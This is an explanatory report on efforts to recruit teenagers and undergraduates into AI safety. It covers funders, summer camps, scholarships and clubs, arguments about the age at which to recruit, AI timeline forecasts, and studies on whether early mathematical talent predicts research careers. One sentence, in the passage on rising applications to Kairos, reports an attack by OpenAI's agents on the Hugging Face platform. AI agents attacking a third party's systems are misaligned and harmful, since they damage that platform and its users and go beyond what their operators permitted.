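# Recruiting high school and undergraduate students into AI safety

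## Who recruits students into AI safety, and how

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2012, summer camps, scholarships, online courses and university clubs have introduced teenagers and undergraduates to this work, in the hope that some will make it a career. Most of the programmes came out of two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationality community. One philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has paid for a large part of them. Another, the Future Fund, also funded them for less than nine months in 2022.

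### The work and the people who do it

Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, a problem called alignment. They also test whether a system could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. People in policy draft laws and standards and advise governments. The worst harm both groups have in mind is existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most work inside institutions. Transformer's late 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* places them at the leading AI companies, in government and at think tanks, with newer protest groups alongside.

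In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Any such count depends on who is considered focused on safety. An engineer who splits the week between safety tests and making the product faster could be counted either way.

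Recruiters seek out students because few of them have settled on a profession, and because one club at a large university can reach thousands of them. Some evidence suggests that clubs have worked before. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. The survey covered people who had ended up in the field, so it doesn't measure how many club members went elsewhere. Chin and Rodskog also have a stake in whether clubs are seen to work, since their project is to found more of them.

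How young a recruit can usefully be depends on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Some recruiters now have very short timelines. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez told listeners that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can still make a difference, and urged them to change jobs at once. If she is right, a fifteen-year-old on a summer course will arrive too late, but an undergraduate might not. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that supports student groups and runs research training, used to estimate that its best participants needed one to three years before their work made a difference. It now estimates five to nine months. That figure covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top tenth of its research trainees and the top 30% in its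 programme for group organisers. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to leave well-paid jobs or drop out of university.

### Effective altruism and the rationality community

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Kahn (2022), in *Fortune*, described its adherents as people who pledge to give away as much of their wealth as they can. Few students have wealth to give, but the movement also argues that the good a person does in a working life depends heavily on the problem they choose to work on. Effective altruists call a problem of this kind, such as AI risk or global poverty, a cause area. 80,000 Hours, an organisation in this movement, describes risks from advanced AI on its *About* page as likely the most pressing issue of all. It also reports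 that it has supported over 1,000 people in shifting their careers toward the problem.

The rationality community, a network centred on the online forum LessWrong, studies how to reason more clearly and has long been concerned with AI risk. Two organisations close to the forum are the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on AI risk since well before the current AI boom. The community took an early interest in school pupils. A post on the forum, *High school students and epistemic rationality*, discusses the value of teaching pupils epistemic rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs. Its author thought the subject might appeal to more pupils than effective altruism would.

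A student who meets one of the movements will usually meet the other. Open Philanthropy funded the summer camp SPARC through the Center for Applied Rationality, and the camp's instructors also teach the core ideas of effective altruism, according to Davey's (2018) interview with its director, *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*.

### The two funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said that its mission had not changed (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across causes including malaria, housing and factory farming.

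Coefficient Giving compares causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since an extra dollar tends to achieve more where there is little. Tractability is how much progress additional money would bring. Its case for funding AI safety relies on neglectedness. It argues that competing companies will spend too little on safety because making their systems more capable brings an immediate reward, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on others.

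In some causes, Open Philanthropy can measure results directly, such as the level of lead in people's blood in its work on lead poisoning. For catastrophic risks, it acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating, and it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Student recruitment falls into this second category. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship scheme for teenagers, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The intermediate goal is to bring more capable people into the field. A grant report could not easily measure whether this makes a catastrophe less likely.

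The Future Fund was the grant-making arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. Its staff said it aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). The fund planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022 and had granted about $100 million when FTX collapsed in November, according to *Future Fund*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The whole team resigned and wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit over possible*).

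For a few months, recruiters of students could apply to two rich funders. The Atlas Fellowship had received $5 million from each by July 2022, according to another EA Forum entry. Since the collapse, the field has relied on one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has moved its money toward older students. It gave Atlas $8.8 million in three grants and renewed SPARC's funding with $560,000 over two years. In 2026 it committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, whose programmes mostly serve undergraduates and people early in their careers. The sums are not strictly comparable, because Kairos will also spend its money on research training, workshops and help for new organisations.

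### Four forms of recruitment

Several of the programmes are talent searches, which look for unusually able young people, usually through tests, competitions or applications. Recruiters have focused most on the mathematics olympiads, national and international contests in which pre-university students solve hard problems.

**Summer camps** admit a few dozen school pupils, most of them strong in mathematics, for one and a half to two weeks. The pupils live together, attend classes on reasoning, machine learning and the risks of AI, and talk with the instructors between classes. SPARC, in California, has invited 30 to 35 pupils a summer, according to Davey, and inspired a European camp, ESPR. SPARC's 2026 session ran for eleven days, based on the dates in the programme directory Borderless (*SPARC*).

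**Scholarship programmes** offer students a large sum of money as well as a camp. The launch post *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* announced $50,000 scholarships and an all-expenses-paid summer programme for about 100 students aged 14 to 19 from anywhere in the world.

**Online courses** take pupils aged about 15 to 19 and last about five weeks, at a few hours a week. Pupils read a set curriculum, discuss it in live seminars with university students as mentors, and work on a project. Leaf (2026) runs four such courses, including one on AI, with sliding-scale fees that can be as low as zero. An earlier notice for British schools, STEM Learning's *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, advertised help with university applications and Oxford and Cambridge interviews, and grants of up to £1,000 for alumni. Leaf's flyer uses the phrase "solving global problems" and does not mention effective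 altruism, but the movement's own opportunities board lists the same summer programme under "Building effective altruism" (*Leaf Summer 2026*).

**University groups** are student-run clubs and are generally the least selective of the four. Newcomers typically join a reading course that lasts about a semester, with weekly small-group discussions, and may go on to a research project. The groups at Harvard and MIT are among the best established, but Chin and Rodskog count groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Kairos supports more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 when it started.

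Scholarships cost far more per student than student groups do. A hundred Atlas scholarships of $50,000 come to $5 million, excluding housing and meals. When Kairos took over the funding of student groups in 2025, it set the first payment to a new group at $500, with more to follow once the organisers had drawn up a budget. One Atlas scholarship would have covered that first payment for a hundred groups. A scholarship scheme therefore has to find students who will each contribute a great deal to the field, whereas a club can be worth funding even if most of its members leave.

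### Dates, 2012 to 2026

- 2012: Five AI researchers and safety advocates found SPARC.
- 2015: Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety.
- June 2017: Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell.
- May 2018: Davey reports that ESPR, with an explicit focus on AI risk, has joined SPARC.
- February 2022: The Future Fund opens.
- March 2022: Open Philanthropy makes its first grant to the Atlas Fellowship.
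- November 2022: FTX collapses and the Future Fund closes.
- April 2023: Atlas receives its third Open Philanthropy grant, of $2 million, which Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023) records.
- November 2023: By this month Atlas is winding up.
- Mid-2024: Kairos starts work.
- July 2025: Open Philanthropy hands the funding of AI safety student groups to Kairos.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
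- July 2026: Chin and Rodskog launch a search for founders of new university groups.
- Later in 2026: Kairos announces its $50 million.

### Telling what a programme changed

Recruiters like to point to successful alumni, who might have succeeded without the programme. Three terms help distinguish the alumni's success from the programme's contribution to it.

A selection effect occurs when a programme's good results come from whom it admitted rather than what it did for them. Leaf's flyer includes praise from a pupil who had qualified six times for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest open only to pupils who do well in an earlier round. If that pupil becomes a distinguished researcher, the course could count this as a success, but someone with that record already had good prospects before the course.

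A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what a participant did and what they would have done without it. Suppose a student joins a university group and takes a job in AI safety at 22. If she would otherwise have discovered the field through a podcast and taken the same job at 23, the group added one year of her work to the field, not a whole career. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and it believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these moves. It admits that this is harder to establish than the count. Its evidence is that many of the 80 had dealt with no other programme, along with surveys taken before and after each course. These surveys can record a change of mind, but they cannot show that it would not have happened without the course.

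The problem is growing because outside events now draw some people into AI safety. Applications to Kairos's research programme rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many applicants said their interest had been caught by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face, so they were already moving towards the field when they applied.

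A near-miss comparison is a study that compares admitted applicants with those who were only just rejected. For example, if a camp with 35 places ranks 200 applicants, the pupils ranked 26 to 35 get in and those ranked 36 to 45 do not, though the two groups differ little on the day of the decision. If seven of the ten admitted pupils and two of the ten rejected pupils work in AI safety a decade later, the camp probably contributed to the difference. Two groups of ten are very small, so a careful study would pool several summers. It would also have to trace the rejected pupils, who have no particular reason to reply.

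Even a well-run comparison of this kind measures the effect only on applicants near the cut-off. Kairos assumes that a small number of exceptional people account for most of its programmes' value. Those people would rank at the top of the list, where there are no similar rejected applicants to compare them with.

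## The case for reaching people before they choose a career

Recruiters who go to schools instead of universities wait longer for results and know less about the people they choose. Their case for doing so has five premises:

1. People choose their degree and first career between about 16 and 21.
2. An early change of direction affects more working years than a late one.
3. Few others advise able teenagers on which problems matter most.
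4. A few people do a large share of the important work.
5. Recruiters can recognise those people while they are still at school.

Some programmes don't need all five to be true. A cheap course for many pupils could be worth running even if the last two are false, but a large scholarship would be hard to justify unless both are true.

### How proponents put it

AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) argued in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* that effective altruists had given up on reaching high school students for the wrong reason. Shlegeris credited many of the points in the post, published on 13 September 2020, to Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy. The post won fourth place and $200 in the EA Forum's monthly contest (Gertler, 2020, *EA Forum Prize*).

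The pessimism about recruiting school pupils came from a few projects that gave pupils a few hours of talks or videos and won over almost none of them. Shlegeris replied that the same approach would fail with a few hundred ordinary university students. The movement's successful university groups could choose from thousands of students at universities that already select for curiosity, and they kept in touch with them for months. He wanted recruiters to do the same with pupils, and knew of only two programmes that came close, the summer camps SPARC and ESPR.

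He also saw advantages in recruiting people young. People seem harder to recruit in their thirties, so some may be open to these ideas only for a limited time. Teenagers have free time, especially between school and university, and more years to practise good habits of reasoning. He added that they have lower standards for how knowledgeable or interesting a recruiter must be. That would make recruiting easier whether or not the recruiter was right.

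The Future of Life Institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023) records a grant of $88,050 to SPARC from the institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University led the project. According to the abstract, AI's effect on society depends on the people who build it as well as on the state of the research, so the next generation of AI researchers should be thoughtful and conscious of safety. The plan was a summer programme for exceptionally gifted pupils, such as competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with classes on AI, on correcting biases in one's own thinking and on choosing a career. The bar for success is lower here than in Shlegeris's argument, because a pupil who became an ordinary AI researcher and took safety seriously would count as a success without joining a safety organisation.

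Leaf, the British provider of online courses, argues that schools reward clever pupils for getting into university and showing how clever they are, but give them little help in working out how to do good. These pupils are already choosing degrees and internships, and without help they may base their choices on family expectations, status or whatever problem the media cover. Meanwhile, it says, many of the most pressing problems lack able applicants and founders.

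### Choices made between 16 and 21

British pupils narrow their options when they choose their A-level subjects at around 15. Leaf first advertised to those aged 16 to 18, then lowered its minimum age to 15 for this reason. Some educational choices are hard to undo. One commenter on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* gave the example of someone who might spend six years on a medical degree before deciding that another career would do more good. Another commenter had met many effective altruists who wished they had heard of the movement in time to study something more practical.

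Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, doubted that the movement had much to tell pupils. Ordinary advice already steers them toward prestigious universities, quantitative subjects and internships. He thought the movement could add far more when someone was choosing a cause or deciding where to donate, because some options could be over 100 times better than others by that person's own values. He also pointed out that a graduate in mathematics or physics can move into a doctorate in economics, computer science or biology, while the reverse is much harder. A seventeen-year-old who takes the ordinary advice and studies mathematics can therefore still go into technical AI safety at 21. A camp for olympiad competitors probably changes even fewer degree choices, since many competitors would study mathematics or computer science anyway.

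The premise behind reaching people before they choose holds reasonably well for degrees, at least in countries where pupils specialise early. It holds poorly for careers, which are even more open than degrees because people also move into AI safety from established jobs elsewhere.

### The number of working years

If people work from age 22 to 65, someone who turns to AI safety at 30 has 35 working years left. Someone who turns to it at 16 or 20 has all 43, because they haven't started work yet. The extra working years are a reason to prefer students to people in mid-career, but not to prefer high school students to undergraduates.

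Reaching pupils early gives them more time to prepare. Todd was sceptical of outreach to schools overall, but agreed that four more years to think about causes and learn about one of them could be quite useful. Shlegeris worried that the extra years might do harm. He had seen people lose interest in intellectual hobbies, such as doing mathematics for fun, after joining the movement because they felt they should be learning about AI safety instead. A recruit who loses these interests at 16 may become a worse thinker.

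Reaching someone early matters most if they couldn't be persuaded later. If a student group would have reached the same person at 19, an earlier camp adds only some preparation.

### Who else advises able teenagers

Shlegeris thought there was less competition for teenagers' time and attention than for adults'. A commenter who had helped run the effective altruism group at Yale disagreed, saying that the pupils recruiters most want are often extremely busy except in the summer.

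Teenagers can now learn from the news that AI might be dangerous. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, observed in October that hardly a day had passed in recent weeks without an industry expert warning about the dangers of AI. Teenagers are less likely to learn from such coverage which degree would help or what a safety researcher does all day, so a programme now adds more by giving practical guidance than by warning them about AI.

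### A few important people, found early

The belief that a few people matter most comes largely from people who run or study recruitment programmes. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, someone who had reviewed the results of similar programmes was excited about the career paths of roughly one in three participants, and thought most of a programme's impact usually came from outliers. The reviewer admitted having an incentive to be optimistic and did not know how much of this success the programmes had caused. Kairos also counts on a few outliers. These are informed opinions, but nobody in this debate has measured how much people's contributions to AI safety differ.

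Even if some people contribute far more than others, a recruiter still has to identify them at 16. Shlegeris conceded that talent is less concentrated in schools than in top universities, and probably harder to assess. Camps use mathematics competitions to identify talent, and long-running studies of gifted children offer evidence on how well mathematical promise lasts. But a good recruit also needs to care about the problem and be willing to work on it, and an olympiad doesn't test for either. Another commenter thought altruism and ambition were easier to judge in university students.

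The same difficulty arises with elite schools. One commenter suggested focusing on the few British schools whose former pupils are unusually influential. Another replied that a school like Eton selects for future influence but not for interest in effective altruism.

### Whether early recruits stay

Shlegeris asked a small workshop of fairly new effective altruists, all focused on the long-term future, who had heard of the movement before they were 18. He recalled that about two-thirds raised their hands. In the larger 2019 survey of effective altruists, however, fewer than 5% of respondents had first heard of the movement before 18, according to David Moss, who analysed the data. Todd noted that the median age of first contact was 22 among those who rated their own engagement at five out of five.

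Moss also compared engagement by the age at which people first got involved, and found that it peaked among those who joined at 20. People who joined at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who joined at 21, and people who joined at 17 matched those who joined at 22 or 23. People who joined at 15 or 16 were a little less engaged, closer to those who joined in their late twenties or thirties, but this estimate is uncertain because there were so few of them. Todd initially thought the data showed much lower engagement among people who joined at 18, until Eli Rose found a mistake.

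These differences are too small to support firm conclusions. The share of early joiners may be low simply because few people had tried to recruit pupils. The survey also reached only people still in touch with the movement. Someone who attended a camp at 16 and lost interest by 19 would probably not have filled it in, so the results are of little use for estimating how often interest fades.

Peter Hurford, who had thought a lot about an earlier school programme called Students for High-Impact Charity, expected students' interest to fade often, because their values may change during four years of university before they do any useful work. He also thought that the typical good student works hard to please authority figures and might sound enthusiastic about views she doesn't hold strongly. If so, a questionnaire on the last day of a camp would overstate its success. Shlegeris had favoured early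 recruitment partly because people who join young change their preferred cause more often, which probably leads more of them to the most important causes. But teenagers would also change causes often if they held their first views loosely.

Todd said a recruiter can talk to an undergraduate about a particular job or a move to another city, while a school pupil first has to find her way to a university group. He would therefore rather make those groups good before sending pupils to them. The former Yale organiser proposed concentrating on the last two years of school and encouraging pupils to join their university's group or start one. They may often have to start one, since by Chin and Rodskog's count most leading US universities have no AI safety group.

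The long wait also makes these disagreements hard to settle. In 2020, one commenter couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the European Union who had attended SPARC, its European offshoot or Students for High-Impact Charity and was now working full-time in effective altruism. The commenter guessed that under 1% of alumni were. Others replied that at least two alumni were at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and that most alumni of the European camp were probably still studying, since it had started in 2016 and took people aged 16 to 19.

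### The cost of waiting

Older recruits can also start work sooner. Shlegeris supposed that useful work loses 10% of its value for each year of delay. High school students are on average four years younger than university students, so recruiting a first-year high school student would be worth about 66% (0.9⁴) as much as recruiting a first-year undergraduate. He thought the high school student might plausibly cost 35% less to recruit, which would cancel the loss.

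He gave no cost figures to support the 35%, and cost per participant varies widely between programmes. An online course might well meet the condition. The Atlas Fellowship is very unlikely to be cheaper per recruit than a student group, unless nearly all the group's members drifted away. Some of the Atlas staff later left to work on AI safety.

The 10% rate was only an example. If advanced AI arrives soon, a year's delay costs far more than that.

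### A sixteen-year-old's dates and the AI forecasts

A pupil who is 16 in December 2026 and leaves school in the summer of 2028 would finish a three-year degree in 2031 or a four-year degree in 2032. If she then took a doctorate lasting three to six years, she would finish it between 2034 and 2038.

The shortest prominent forecast leaves the pupil no time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. At the end of 2027, the pupil would be in her last year of school.

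The forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which revised its dates sharply in November. METR, which tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

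The group's earlier forecasts had moved more slowly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an AI able to replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's dates only slightly. Then Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027. A programme for sixteen-year-olds has to plan at least five years ahead, and one of the best-informed forecasters it can consult has just moved his estimate by about three years.

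Other close observers are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman researcher that year at not far below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October.

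The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, reports much longer forecasts. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

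A survey by the research group AI Impacts falls in between. In December 2024, Portfolio reports, 1,580 researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 as the date when every occupation could be automated, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

The longer forecasts may well be too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Most of the forecasters he checked expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The short and long forecasts also concern different milestones, since an AI could take over AI research before it could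 do every desk job.

Suppose a career is useful if it begins before the AI arrives, and the chance of arrival is the same every year. If the even-odds date is T years away, a career starting in t years has a 0.5^(t/T) chance of beginning in time. A recruit who starts four years later than another is therefore worth 0.5^(4/T) as much. The table compares the pupil, who graduates in mid-2032, with a student who is 20 now and graduates in mid-2028. For the AI Futures Project, it uses the end of 2027 as the even-odds date because that is the latest date consistent with an arrival "likely" in that year.

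| Forecast | Even-odds date | Chance the pupil starts work in time | Her value relative to the 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | end of 2027 | 2% | 6% |
| Shlegeris's 10% a year | mid-2033 | 56% | 66% |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | 2042 | 79% | 84% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 85% | 89% |

Shlegeris's rate of loss, 10% a year, has the same effect as an even-odds date about six and a half years away, though he didn't derive it from a forecast. If the date is after about 2040, the four-year delay loses little value, and a modest saving in recruitment costs would make up for it. If the date is in the early 2030s, the case is close and depends on whether pupils really are a third cheaper to recruit. If it is the end of 2029, a pupil would have to cost less than 40% as much to recruit as an undergraduate, and on the AI Futures Project's forecast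 no realistic saving would be enough. A doctorate would weaken the case further. If the pupil finished one in mid-2037, her chance of starting in time would be 63% on the AI Impacts date and practically nil on the shortest forecast.

Few funders can be certain which forecast is right. A funder who thought the even-odds date was equally likely to be 2027 or 2050 would give the pupil a 44% chance of starting in time and the 20-year-old undergraduate a 66% chance. Recruiting the pupil would still be worth about two-thirds as much as recruiting the undergraduate, because on the short forecast the undergraduate usually arrives too late as well. Recruiting someone who could start next month would be worth much more than recruiting either.

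Zvi warns against plans that need more time than a 2027 timeline allows, and equally against plans that fail if AI takes longer. Funding sixteen-year-olds is a bet on AI taking longer. The slowdown that Lifland and colleagues are calling for would also make that funding more valuable, since their forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

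## How well early mathematical talent predicts adult research

Summer camp organizers recruit from among olympiad competitors because they expect teenagers who excel at mathematics to become unusually good researchers. In two large datasets, early talent is associated with a much higher chance of a research career. For one, psychologists in the United States gave a university entrance test to children of about 13 and followed them into middle age. For the other, two economists traced 4,710 competitors from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) through their doctorates, papers and prizes. However, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed evidence on more than 34,000 of the world's top adult performers and concluded that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people.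 These findings are compatible, and they matter for different decisions.

### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The psychologist Julian Stanley launched this study in September 1971. Fifty years earlier, Lewis Terman had used individual IQ tests to find 1,528 gifted children, whom he tracked for decades. Stanley was especially interested in future scientists. He thought a test of mathematical reasoning would find more of them than a test of general intelligence, and he could give it to a roomful of children at once.

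The test was the SAT, which American pupils normally take at about 17 to apply to university. A test written for 13-year-olds is too easy to tell the most able apart, because children in the top 1% and the top 0.01% will both get nearly everything right. On the SAT's mathematics section, boys in the earliest group averaged 539 out of 800, and a child needed 700 before age 13 to count as one in 10,000.

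The study grew to five cohorts and more than 5,000 people, according to Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*. The two psychologists have directed it together since Stanley retired. Two surveys of their participants contain most of what is known about careers:

- **The top 1% group** took the test in 1972–74 or 1976–78 and scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, report on 1,650 of them at about 50, with a response rate of 72%.
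- **The top 0.01% group** took it in 1980–83 and scored in the top 0.01% for either mathematical or verbal reasoning. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed 320 of them to the age of 38, partly by searching for them on Google.

| Outcome | US population | Top 1% group, about 50 | Top 0.01% group, by 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 2% | about 33% | 44% |
| Patent | 1% | 8% | 15% |
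| Tenure at a major research university | far below 2% | 4.1% | 7.5% |

The doctorates in the last column include medical and law degrees, which the population figure probably leaves out, so the true contrast is somewhat smaller. The rates are still many times higher than normal. They also keep rising within the top 1%, although the top 0.01% group had about ten fewer years to earn patents and tenure. Of the 259 equally able children Duke University found in a separate search, 37% held doctorates, 9% held patents and 4.3% had tenure at research-intensive universities by age 40. Stanley's top group may therefore have done a little better than such children usually do.

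A quarter of the top 1% group had published at least one refereed article. Together they had 7,572 articles, 681 patents and $358 million in research grants. In the top 0.01% group, 59 people had published 392 refereed papers in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Grant totals are a doubtful measure of achievement because they reflect the cost of research rather than its findings.

The results also bear on the belief that a few people do a large share of the important work. Seven members of the top 0.01% group had each received over $1 million in grants, and together they accounted for more than 77% of the group's grant money. One person had produced 500 of the group's 872 musical works. Kell and colleagues take this as a sign that output is very unequal even among people of exceptional ability. This is only partly encouraging for recruiters, because the test had little room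 to pick out the seven people with the large grants in advance. All 320 members of the group had passed it, and many had scored close to the SAT's maximum as children.

Children whose mathematical score was high relative to their verbal score tended to go into science and engineering, while those with the opposite profile tended to go into the humanities and writing. Those who became lawyers had profiles in between. A search based on mathematics alone will therefore probably miss many of the people best suited to AI policy.

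Waiting a few years makes prediction easier. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% as children with 586 people who had joined the study as graduate students. About half of the first group earned doctorates, compared with nearly four-fifths of the second. This gap is unsurprising because the graduate students had already shown that they wanted a research degree. But the organizers of a university group can see which members have made that choice, while the organizers of a camp for sixteen-year-olds have to guess who will make it.

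### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The IMO is an annual contest for pupils under 20. Each country sends up to six competitors, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. Slightly fewer than half of the competitors win a medal. Everyone attempts the same problems, so scores, unlike school marks, can be compared across countries.

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) covers everyone who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. It records who had earned a doctorate in mathematics, how many mathematics papers each person had published by 2015, and how often other papers had cited them. It also records who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field, and who had won the Fields Medal, one of its highest prizes.

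About 22% had taken a doctorate in mathematics, a third of them at one of ten leading departments. The average score was 16 out of 42. Among competitors from the same country and year, each extra point went with:

- an extra percentage point in the chance of a mathematics doctorate;
- 2.6% more publications;
- 4.3% more citations.

A competitor with 30 points was thus about 20 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate than one with 10. Each point on the two hardest problems raised the chance of a doctorate by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for each point on the other four.

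Score was still a weak predictor of whether any one contestant would take a doctorate in mathematics. The paper's counts imply that nearly 40% of gold medallists did, compared with a little over a quarter of silver and bronze medallists and about 15% of those without a medal. Score, country and year of competition together explained only about 15% of the variation in who took the degree.

Olympiad medallists stood out most in the rarest achievements. Agarwal and Gaule compared them with everyone who had earned a doctorate in mathematics between 1990 and 2010. Medallists who had become mathematicians published more papers than graduates of the ten leading departments, and the gap was far wider for prizes and invitations to the International Congress of Mathematicians. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal as a doctoral graduate of a leading department, but fewer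 than a dozen people in the olympiad sample won it, so one or two more winners in either group would change that ratio a good deal. Agarwal and Gaule also stress that a person does not need a high score to become a successful mathematician. Some people dislike contests, and others discover mathematics later.

### The same score in a rich and a poor country

About half of the competitors came from low- or middle-income countries. They scored no worse than the others but produced less mathematics afterwards. A competitor from a low-income country was about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than one from a high-income country with the same score in the same year, and only about half as likely to earn one at a leading department. Agarwal and Gaule reported a gap in output of 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations, but they read these percentages directly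 from differences in logarithms. The exact figures are about 29% and 43%. The gap was smaller for competitors from middle-income countries.

Competitors from poorer countries who didn't become mathematicians don't seem to have moved to other university subjects or to visible jobs in industry, at least among the medallists, whose employment the economists checked by hand. If competitors from poorer countries had published at the same rate as those from rich countries, the whole sample would have produced about 10% more papers.

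The paper gives several possible reasons but cannot determine which is correct. Pupils in poorer countries may treat the olympiad as a route into university and care less about mathematics itself. They may have trained harder for the contest, so that the same score reflects less ability. Or they may have been equally able and interested, but gone on to weaker universities and needed to earn money quickly.

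How much a scholarship would help depends on the reason for the gap. If money and universities explain it, a scholarship could have a much larger counterfactual effect for a high scorer from a poor country than for one from a rich country, who already had good prospects. If the gap reflects a lack of interest in research, the money would change little. Agarwal and Gaule favour fellowships for exceptional students and better mathematical training in developing countries, but acknowledge that they have not worked out the costs.

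### A worked example with a million people

People who score high on a test can be many times more likely than others to have a research career, even though most of them never have one and most researchers never scored high. Kell and colleagues use 2% as the share of Americans who earn a doctorate. For people in the top 1% of ability, they give a rate of 23%, which comes from an earlier report than the 2014 survey.

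| | Top 1% on the test | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a doctorate | 2,300 | 17,700 | 20,000 |
| Do not | 7,700 | 972,300 | 980,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

High scorers, those in the top 1%, have a 23% chance of earning a doctorate, nearly 13 times the 1.8% chance for everyone else. Yet 88.5% of the doctorates go to people outside the top 1%. That share would still be more than 80% if high scorers earned doctorates at the higher rate of one-third from the 2014 survey.

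Much of this follows from the sizes of the groups. High scorers are 1% of the population and people with doctorates are 2%, so even if every high scorer earned a doctorate, half of all doctorates would go to other people.

That limit disappears for rarer careers. In the 2014 survey, 4.1% of the top 1% group had tenure at a major research university, which would be 410 of the 10,000 high scorers. Suppose that one person in 1,000 gets such a post. There would then be 1,000 of these professors among the million people, and 41% of the professors would have been high scorers. If only one person in 2,000 gets such a post, the share would be 82%. Both overall rates are invented, but they show that a test can miss most people with doctorates and still identify a large share of those in a much smaller profession. An individual high scorer is still unlikely to get such a post, since about 96% never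 do.

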